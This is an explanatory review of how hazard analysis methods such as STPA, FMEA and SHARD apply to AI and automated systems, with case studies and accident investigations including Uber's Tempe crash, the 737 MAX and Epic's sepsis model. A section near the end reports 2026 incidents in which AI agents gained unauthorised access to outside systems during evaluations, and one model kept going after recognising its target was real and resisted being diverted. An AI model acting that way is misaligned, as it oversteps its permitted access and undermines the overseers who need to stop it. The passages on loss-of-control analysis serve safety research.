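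Suppose a woman with chronic pain pays cash for her medicine because she has no insurance. Jatho and colleagues note that the method of payment affects the score, so poorer patients may score higher. The table traces her case from the loss back to a requirement a designer could act on. The patient is invented, and so is the requirement, because the researchers left the wording of requirements to developers. The links between the two come from the researchers' analysis.

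| Link | Content | Could analysts write it before a model existed? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The patient dies of an overdose | Yes |
| Hazard | Her doctor has abandoned her and her pain is untreated | Yes |
| Control structure | The programme gives the doctor her score and also adds it to the doctor's own total | Yes, from the planned workflow |
| Unsafe control action | Her score is too high | Yes, as a possibility, but not how often it would happen |
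| Loss scenario | Cash payments raise her score, and the doctor refuses to treat her in order to protect the total | The doctor's motive, yes; the effect of cash payments depends on the data and the model |
| Design requirement | The programme must not count patients' scores against doctors, and a doctor who stops treatment because of a score must first arrange other care | Yes |

Most of the chain can be worked out from a description of the programme alone. A state could put the requirement into its rules before choosing a vendor. If it waited until the programme was running, it would have to change a rating system that doctors had already adapted to.

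The model's error rates cannot be worked out from the workflow, so they have to wait. Jatho and colleagues cite work by Kilby, who studied models built on similar data. Among the 1 percent of patients with the highest scores, only 11 percent were true positives, and that group contained 37 percent of all the true positives. At those rates, the model would flag 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, of whom 110 would need help and 890 would be false alarms. It would miss about 187 others who needed help. A state would need these figures to judge how many patients the second half of the requirement would have to protect.

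### Hazards in the making of a model

Much of the danger in a learned model comes from its developers' choices, which STPA can also treat as control actions. Jatho and colleagues did this in a second analysis, of face recognition in criminal investigations. Five people, four of whom had worked on the prescription study, listed 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions.

The analysis divided the developers' work into three phases: framing the problem and choosing data, building the model, and running and auditing it. The first phase contains six decisions, including how to define success, which photographs to accept and how often to update the database. Updating it too rarely means the photographs no longer match people's ageing faces, while updating it too often gives mislabelled photographs more chances to get in. In the last phase, someone has to choose when a fall in performance should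 trigger an alert. Staff will start to ignore alerts that come too easily, and will act too late if alerts come too rarely.

The team could identify some of these hazards without a trained model. For example, before collecting any photographs, it could ask what would happen if nobody defined success in terms of wrongful arrests. It could also foresee others at that stage, such as a difference in error rates between demographic groups, but would need test results to measure them.

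In one of the team's loss scenarios, a man looks like the person in a police photograph. The software suggests him as a match, a witness wrongly agrees, and a judge issues a warrant. The researchers also note that a system with 99.9 percent accuracy would misidentify about 5,400 people if police ran it on all 5.4 million adults in New York City. They accept that such failures were already well known, and claim only that STPA gives developers a repeatable way to find and discuss them. A second team could have tested whether the method is repeatable by analysing the same system without seeing the first team's tables.

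### Where FMEA and HAZOP begin

An engineer using FMEA on the prescription programme would list its parts and how each could fail. The parts include the database, the connection to pharmacies, the model and the doctor's screen. If the connection to pharmacies fails, recent prescriptions are missing, so the score is too low and a doctor may prescribe too much.

Many teams then rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three ratings to decide what to fix first. A failure rated 9, 2 and 5 scores 90, and so does one rated 3, 6 and 5, although the first might kill somebody and the second might only waste a few hours. The scores help to sort a long list, but a team that relied on them alone could delay fixing a deadly failure.

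FMEA works best when a part breaks. In the case of the woman who pays cash, the database, the model and the screen all work as designed. An engineer could add the doctor to the list of parts and "refuses treatment" to the list of failures, but the method doesn't prompt this.

HAZOP, which dates from the 1960s, relies on guide words to suggest how each part of a design might depart from what engineers intended. A version for computer systems, SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), has five guide words:

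- omission, when a service is never delivered
- commission, when it is delivered without being needed
- early
- late
- value, when the information is wrong.

Applying "late" to the prescription score would lead directly to the out-of-date score that the STPA team passed over. Applying "value" might lead to the score of another patient with the same name.

The guide words are similar to the questions in STPA's third step, so the methods differ less than their supporters sometimes suggest. The main difference is that an STPA team can ask its questions before there is a detailed design, working from losses and a rough diagram.

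### A robot that supports patients during a mammogram

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used both SHARD and STPA on a robot that was still a prototype. Women with little upper-body strength may be unable to hold the positions that a mammogram requires, and radiographers cannot hold patients in place because of the radiation. The robot, which the team is developing at the University of York, supports the patient with two arms, tracks her posture with thermal sensors and measures how hard it is pushing.

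The team worked out the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and representatives of people with spinal injuries. They broke it into eight steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient, and wrote 19 requirements. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and lawyers then used SHARD's guide words to examine the diagram. For the STPA, the team focused on mistakes that a radiographer or patient might make.

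A reasonable specification can still be dangerous. One of the original requirements was that the robot respond to the radiographer's commands in less than a second. The analysts saw that a prompt response could hurt a patient who was not yet ready, so they changed the requirement. The robot now has to confirm that it has started up properly, that the patient's posture is valid and that she is ready, and the one-second limit applies only after those checks.

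The analysts revised all 19 requirements and added eight. The team recorded which method led to each change, and the following totals are counted from those records.

| | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requirements revised | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New requirements | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Of the 27 changes, 20 each came from only one of the two methods, so a team that had used only SHARD or only STPA might have missed several of them. But the totals do not show which method is better, because the STPA was done after SHARD and deliberately left out technical faults that SHARD had already found. Reversing the order, or applying STPA to the whole system, could have produced quite different totals.

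Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many of the hazards come from poor timing, premature actions and misunderstandings, even when every component works properly. This is partly because their analysis focused on human mistakes. The finding still led to useful changes. A patient may meet the robot only once every three years, so training her to use it safely is unrealistic. Under the new requirements, the X-ray instead stays locked until her posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, she has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed.

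Making these changes at the prototype stage was probably much easier than refitting robots in clinics would have been. The trial can't show how much harm the changes will prevent, because the analysts worked from a model of the procedure and no clinic was using the robot.

### Three systems and one lead analyst

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines whether STPA needs changes for different kinds of AI, using three systems. One, in the Netherlands, uses linear regression to warn clinicians that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. Another, in Canada, is an algorithm for an artificial pancreas that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to learn how much insulin to give each patient. The third is a group of image generators that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

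The lead author did all three analyses, and her co-authors reviewed them. Her preparation varied a great deal. For the sepsis warning, she met the developers once and relied mainly on a published article. For the insulin system, she met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. She drew three control diagrams for each system.

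In the sepsis case, the analyst found a hazard that an accuracy test of the model could have missed. Even if the model performs acceptably, a clinician who misunderstands the alert may order a blood test at the wrong time and misdiagnose the baby. A wrong alert is more dangerous when the hospital requires doctors to follow it than when they can treat it as advice, because the software is then in effect controlling the doctor. An analyst can raise this before the hospital buys the system, but the hospital can change the rule years later.

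The image generators' developers often used data that other people had collected earlier, with no regular way to report problems back to them. Rismani and colleagues also identified scenarios in which a developer retrained a model, or users found new uses for it, faster than anyone updated the safeguards. They consider such scenarios unusual in traditional STPA, which assumes that a system's capabilities stay fixed. This is a reason to begin the analysis early and to revise it later, because the original tables may no longer describe the system.

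The researchers used this work to write a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which they improved after a trial with students on a graduate course. It keeps STPA's four steps. Its main additions are a broader idea of loss, which includes lost privacy and creativity, and diagrams in which the same software can be the controller in one situation and be controlled in another.

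The lead author checked her hazards against published research and asked specialists about them. This is reasonable for removing implausible hazards but less useful for finding ones the specialists had also overlooked. Dobbe had already recommended Leveson's approach to the AI field in 2022, and so was not a neutral judge of the method.

### A drone in the wind

Some learned systems are hard to draw as a control structure because one neural network does everything. A conventional drone has separate programs for navigation, stability and obstacle avoidance, and an analyst can examine each one. A drone trained by reinforcement learning may have a single network that turns sensor readings into movements.

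In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone over 20 million steps to deliver packages in a forest while staying at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They divided its flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and presented results for the second phase. Using STPA's questions, they listed four ways in which avoidance could go wrong. The drone might fail to avoid a tree, swerve when nothing was there, react too late, or react too weakly.

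They then tested the drone with different winds and arrangements of trees. It got past a single tree in every flight with no wind. At 4.5 metres per second, it succeeded 95 percent of the time, at 9 metres per second 55 percent, and at 18 metres per second 40 percent. The researchers attributed most of the failures to the drone reacting too strongly or too weakly.

All 20 flights without wind counted as successes, but the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre safety limit allowed. A team that had looked only at the success rate would have missed this. Writing down the limit beforehand gave the researchers a reason to measure the distance.

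STPA may not have been needed to discover the weakness in wind, since an experienced test engineer would probably have tried flying a drone in wind anyway. The researchers did not run an ordinary test programme for comparison, so the trial can't separate the effect of the hazard analysis from that of the additional testing.

They were also more confident than the data justify when they judged the drone safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second in conditions that closely matched its training. If the 95 percent success rate came from 20 flights, the number whose paths they plotted, one flight failed. The true failure rate could then be as high as about 22 percent, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

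Most of this method requires a trained model. The team can define losses, hazards and the minimum distance before training, but it needs the trained model to find out when the drone reacts too weakly. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore intended each round of testing to lead to more training. They added practice in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report whether the retrained drone did better.

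### Frontier AI and a pilot at Google

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) argues that the safety procedures of companies building the most capable general AI models rely mainly on workshops and expert discussions to identify hazards, and that a systematic method would leave fewer gaps. Mylius demonstrates one such method, STPA, on a hypothetical AI company that uses a language model in its research and needs to keep its confidential code from leaving the company.

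The analysis identified technical, human and organisational causes that an earlier outline of a safety case for the same situation had not made explicit. The outline was never meant to be complete, so finding additional causes was not a very demanding test. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to study how people might lose control of an AI system. They turned the usual parts of a control loop, such as the controller and its sensors, into a checklist that prompts analysts to consider how AI could weaken each part.

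The researchers limited the work to a simple control system that is already in operation. Their framework does not yet fully cover groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves or arrangements in which nobody is clearly in charge. It also assumes that the system exists, so it does not help anyone decide whether to build a more capable one. This is a serious gap for early analysis, because the decision to build comes before all the others. The researchers say it is still an open question whether the framework could apply to AI with general or superhuman abilities.

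The most concrete figures on how much work STPA takes come from a pilot at Google that did not involve machine learning. Mylius cites a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects that Google could have fixed earlier if the analysis had come first, which would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If the engineers worked half-time, the analysis took about five person-months, or a little over one for each incident.

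That seems a very good return, but it is judged in hindsight. Engineers who know about an incident can easily recognise its cause in a table, but they might not have noticed the same entry among many others beforehand. A full account would also include the time engineers would have spent on defects that never caused trouble. The incidents were failures of service, so the pilot is better evidence about reliability than about injuries.

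### What a count of hazards can show

The prescription study reported 13 unsafe control actions and the face recognition study reported 32. The face recognition team studied more decisions and divided them differently, so the higher count does not mean that the system was more dangerous or that its analysts were better. Jatho and colleagues cut their list of losses from about 30 to five without changing the programme. The length of a list is a poor measure of the method because a team can lengthen it by splitting one hazard into three.

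A better test would give several teams the same description of a system, randomly assign each team a method and allow them the same number of hours. The teams would have to be unaware of any problems that had later occurred in the real system. Independent judges would then compare each team's list of hazards with those problems, without knowing which team had used which method. Such a trial could measure how many problems the analysts missed and how many false alarms they raised.

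Even without a list of known problems, two teams working separately can get a rough idea of how much they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 15 are half of the total, which would be 30. The general formula is

estimated total = (hazards found by team A × hazards found by team B) / hazards found by both.

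Together, the two teams have found 25 hazards, so about five are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because some hazards are easier to find than others. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes their lists overlap more and lowers the estimate. The formula also can't detect a kind of hazard that both teams tend to miss.

Rismani and colleagues recommend a simpler form of this check, in which several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. They accept that an analysis reflects the views and values of whoever carries it out. Jatho and colleagues think that STPA depends on the experts in the team much more than conventional safety analysis does. They found their sociologist's contribution valuable even in the second study, after the sociologist had left the team. The lack of independent repetitions is therefore more serious, because a good result may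 be due to the skill of a single analyst.

In all of these trials, the people who chose or adapted the method also judged its results. No trial had a comparison group doing ordinary engineering work. A developer deciding how to spend the first month of a project can take the trials as good evidence that a small team can produce specific and sensible requirements from documents and interviews. The trials give no estimate of how many injuries those requirements would prevent.

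### Language models as analysts

STPA involves a lot of repetitive work. A diagram with 40 control actions leads to 160 questions in the third step, and each positive answer needs at least one loss scenario. Mylius suggests that language models could do some of this work, because the method divides it into small, well-defined tasks. Each entry also refers back to a hazard and a loss, so a person can check why it is there.

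This might make early analysis more practical for small teams. They could also repeat it whenever the developer changed the model, which a team of experts could rarely do by hand.

Missed hazards are likely to be the main difficulty. Suppose a system has 40 real hazards and a language model lists 50, of which 30 are real. A reviewer can remove the 20 false entries, which takes time but is straightforward. The reviewer must also find the 10 missing hazards, and may be less inclined to look for them after reading 50 plausible entries. The radiologists who did worse after seeing wrong suggestions give some reason to worry about this.

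A second language model might miss the same hazards, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. It would be safer for people to write their own list first and then use the model to look for additions, so that its omissions could not influence them.

Mylius cites Graydon and Lehman, who studied using language models to write safety arguments and concluded in 2025 that people should treat the practice as experimental until research showed that it worked. Mylius expects newer models to be considerably more reliable. Better general performance would help, but developers would still want to know how many hazards the model missed on systems like theirs.

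### Models with no fixed use

Hazard analysis normally starts with a system's purpose. A general-purpose model can write a poem, summarise a contract or suggest a dose of medicine, and its developer can't list everything people will do with it. Sceptics may therefore doubt that anyone can analyse such a model's hazards before release.

When studying the image generators, Rismani and colleagues considered "use of the demo" too vague to analyse, because nobody could say which hazards a person could control. They instead analysed the making of one output, a storyboard for a video. The artist chooses the prompt, filters screen the request and the picture, and someone decides whether to publish it. An analyst can examine each of those steps. The researchers analysed the developer's choices of data, model and filters separately.

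This works when somebody has chosen a use for the system. A hospital that wants a language model to summarise patients' records can analyse that task, even though the model's developer did not have hospitals in mind. But the hospital may lack information about the model's training, and the developer may know nothing about the ward, so they would need to share what they know before either could finish the analysis.

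Hazard analysis works less well for uses that nobody chose on behalf of an organisation, such as a doctor privately asking a chatbot about a dose, because there is no project in which to carry it out and no manager to receive it. The developer can still consider broad types of harm, such as dangerous medical advice, and decide which requests the model should refuse. Mylius similarly suggests that AI companies start with the losses they consider most serious instead of trying to cover everything, and reuse parts of one analysis in the next.

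The objection is therefore a strong one against any claim to have found all the hazards of a general-purpose model, but much weaker against analysing a particular safety-critical use before an organisation adopts it.

### False confidence

A finished analysis can also make people feel safer than they are. Its tables are detailed, its entries have numbers, and each requirement refers to a hazard. A manager who was not involved may take all this as proof that the system is safe and cut the budget for testing. If the analysts have missed a serious hazard, the organisation could then be worse off than one that knew it had done no analysis and remained cautious.

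Rismani and colleagues reply that STPA at least makes some omissions visible. Because the analysis starts with a list of losses, a patients' group can read the list and complain that privacy is missing. This is an advantage over an unrecorded informal discussion, provided that people outside the team can see the list. STPA helps less with a missing loss scenario, which only someone with detailed knowledge of the system is likely to notice.

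Mylius acknowledges that critics find STPA slow, expensive and heavy on process. In reply, Mylius cites the Nimrod Review, a British inquiry that drew lessons about safety cases from the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in Afghanistan, and recommends keeping the analysis focused on action. A hospital could do this by assigning each serious hazard to a named person with a deadline for dealing with it, so that unfinished entries are easy to spot.

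The design may also change after the analysis, and Stefanakos and colleagues warn that SHARD's findings lose much of their value if the finished system differs from the one analysed. In their project, the requirement to lock the X-ray protects people only once engineers have built the lock and shown that it works. They present their results as material for later checks, not as proof that the robot is safe. They next plan to test the revised requirements and run usability studies, simulations and eventually clinical trials.

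## Accident investigations

Accident investigators start from an injury and work back to the decisions that allowed it, whereas the trials of hazard analysis started from a design and stopped before anyone could count injuries. Investigation reports can show whether a hazard was foreseeable, whether anyone had looked for it, and how early someone could have removed it.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

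On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to build a timeline of the last seconds before the crash.

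| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
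| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian from about 350 feet away, so the main difficulty was predicting where she would go. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict a direction, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow the lane, but she was walking across it.

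Uber's software could recognise pedestrians, but its designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to them. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured movement if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It could not, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

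The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system switched on. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

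The last safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Even so, people in the division knew about important parts of the hazard. Trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber also caught 18 operators using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissing nine and retraining the rest. But supervisors rarely checked the video from inside the cars,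 and in autumn 2017 the company reduced the crew from two people to one.

Before training any model, a team could have asked how the car would respond to someone crossing mid-block, and could have seen that a one-second delay, weak braking and a single operator left very little protection. The switching classifications would have been harder to assess that early. Analysts can expect a classifier's output to change sometimes, but they would probably need test data to learn how often it changes and for whom.

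Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, but this experience had not led the company to correct the fault. Even if every trip had been an independent test without a death, the rule of three would only have shown that the death rate was below about one in 17,000 trips.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Uber could therefore have expected some inattention and planned for it, although analysing the software would probably not have stopped the operator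 from watching television.

Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months later, after changing its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It had also removed the one-second delay, made the software keep an object's earlier positions, and put a second person back in each car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 miles an hour. In Uber's simulation, the new software would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

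Uber could probably have made most of these changes before the crash, since none seems to have required a scientific discovery. Uber also made them quickly, which counts against the argument that late changes to a learned system are always too expensive.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX used conventional automation, with no machine learning, but it is relevant here because Boeing analysed the hazards of a flight-control function and then made the function more powerful.

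A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157 (Claims Journal, *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes*, 2020). In both crashes, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed it down in response.

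Boeing originally intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and allowed it to move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An NTSB report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), examined how Boeing had assessed the function. Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause this. That failure would also set off other warnings, such as a shaking control column and alerts about airspeed and altitude, which the crews of the two aircraft that crashed had to deal with but the pilots in the tests did not.

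Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. According to the House of Representatives' transport committee in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. Boeing also expected pilots who had never heard of MCAS to handle its malfunctions, as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports.

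The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also lacked complete information when it certified the aircraft. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that Boeing did not share critical changes to MCAS with the agency and was slow to provide a formal safety risk assessment. Boeing also presented the software as a modification of an existing system, which eased certification.

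The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and very weak oversight by the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) also lists pressure to compete with Airbus and keep to the production schedule. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it is a political document as well as an investigation. But the independent NTSB also found fault with the assumptions about pilots.

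Boeing started its hazard analysis of MCAS early, but the analysis was still inadequate. It would have been useful to revisit it in 2016, when engineers gave MCAS more authority and could have worked through a sensor failure again from the pilots' point of view. An employee might have been able to prompt this, since AirInsight (2020) reports that Boeing dismissed or did not adequately address employees' concerns about MCAS.

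The crashes also show the danger of relying on operational experience. The first accident revealed the hazard, but airlines were still flying the aircraft when the second happened less than five months later.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch tax officials wrongly accused families of fraud, stopped payments to them and demanded repayments that many could not afford, leaving them in debt. A parliamentary committee reported on the affair in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), and the Dutch government resigned the following month.

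The tax office used a model that learned from earlier applications to score new ones for risk, and officials then reviewed those with the highest scores. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's inputs included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International added in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials were not told why a score was high, so although their review was meant to be a safeguard, they had little to check the score against.

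The harm was severe mostly because of the law and the way officials and judges applied it. If a parent could not account for even a small part of the childcare costs, the tax office could demand the whole year's benefit back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials could also suspect families in groups without needing a risk score. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families whose benefits had been stopped after officials became suspicious of their childminding agency.

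Two hypothetical cases help to separate these causes. If the tax office had picked families at random, the repayment rule would still have ruined some of them, but non-citizens would not have faced the extra risk that the model created. If the office had kept the model but asked only for the disputed amount, a false alarm would usually have meant some paperwork and a small bill. The model influenced which families came under suspicion, but the law and the officials largely determined what happened to them afterward. It is not clear how many of the families came to officials' attention because of a score.

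Before the tax office built the model, an analyst could have learned from the rules what a lost receipt would cost an honest parent, and could have questioned the use of citizenship as an input. But the office did not act in time on the warnings it did receive. The Ombudsman criticized it, and in 2017 one of its own legal advisers recommended that it compensate families from the group investigation. The office could also have failed to act on a hazard analysis unless someone had the authority to stop the recoveries.

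### AI agents under evaluation in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. The companies carried out or commissioned most of the published investigations, so these are less independent than the NTSB's.

Anthropic found three such incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A test environment that should have been isolated was connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that provided the environment, knew about it. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It had also incorrectly told its models that they had no internet access.

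Anthropic had turned off the safeguards it normally puts around its public models because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Safety therefore depended heavily on the test environment being isolated. Anthropic says checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also says both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

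Analysts could have identified this hazard without predicting the models' behaviour, by asking who would confirm that the environment was isolated and how anyone would know if it was not. Anthropic acknowledges that an environment with only fictional targets can appear low-risk. The earliest incidents dated from April, but the company began its review in July, after OpenAI disclosed an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

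Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. One came in late May, when an internal team noticed some of the agents' unexpected activity, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026). By then, a procedure for stopping tests after unexplained behaviour would probably have been more useful than a longer list of hazards.

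The two companies disagree about how much the models' behaviour contributed to the incidents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded its incident was as much a failure of alignment (the agents did not behave as their developers intended) as a failure of security. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the models, and it acknowledges that one of them continued after recognising that its target was real. If the models' behaviour was part of the cause, better isolation would address only part of the hazard.

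The most detailed outside investigation was a 91-page analysis of the OpenAI incident by METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warning in late May fell outside that period. The analysis is therefore better evidence about how the agents behaved during the incident than about whether managers could have prevented it.

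The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed a similar problem in August. Agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions in its own tests, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches* (2026). Anthropic reviewed the case involving its model and reported in October that the model was very hard to divert once it had begun, even when the company told it that it was dealing with real people, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). An analyst who had relied on a person to correct the agent in time would have overestimated that safeguard.

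After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the cases did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases make a pattern more plausible. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents by October, most of them from May or June, and the company had found or published them only months later. Some of the delay may have come from deciding what to publish, but OpenAI discovered three of the four newest entries only in August or September. Organisations that plan to learn from early use need to find their failures sooner.

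### Selection and hindsight

Investigators study accidents, so they seldom learn how common the weaknesses they find are in projects without accidents. Suppose that 80 of 100 projects have no safety plan and that 10 projects have accidents at random. About eight of those 10 will have no plan, even though plans made no difference. To show that the missing plan mattered, investigators would also have to look at the 90 projects without accidents. The NTSB had good reasons to criticise Uber's lack of a plan, but it did not compare Uber with other companies testing similar cars.

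Anthropic's review partly avoids this problem because it covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet, not just those that had caused complaints. Reviewers found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500, though they may have missed some. That figure applies to one company's tests.

Hindsight also makes hazards look more obvious than they were. The investigators in Tempe knew that the important failure involved a woman with a bicycle, at night, away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers would have had to pick that combination out of a very long list of possible ones. Uber's simulations of the repaired software have the same weakness, because they used the crash that prompted the repairs. They show that the new software could handle that situation, but they don't show that the engineers would have thought of it beforehand.

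What people wrote or did before the harm is better evidence that they could have foreseen it. Uber's training with dummies, the doubts inside Boeing and the Ombudsman's report are all evidence of this kind. But investigators search the files for warnings about the accident that happened. If Boeing's engineers had raised 200 concerns about different parts of an aircraft and one had come true, the investigation would have concentrated on that one. None of the investigations counted the warnings about harms that never occurred, so a manager cannot learn from them how many false alarms to expect for each warning that proves correct.

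## Safety records of deployed systems

To calculate how often a system injures people, analysts need the number of injuries and a measure of use, such as patients treated or miles driven. Public records of machine learning systems seldom include both, and many count recalls, alerts or press reports instead of injuries.

### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it adequately.

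Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 percent, even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of stays. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is random guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

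Much of the gap came from what Epic had trained the model to predict. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when clinicians intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, pointed out that the model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when. Such a model can score well on old records and still do little for patients whose sepsis the staff have overlooked. An analyst could have found this design flaw before any hospital used the model by asking which patients the alert would help.

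Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Epic said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit, but it amounts to one such patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss even more sepsis cases.

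The model's performance also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests in which the model's area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model performed worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

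Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company said it began the redesign in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

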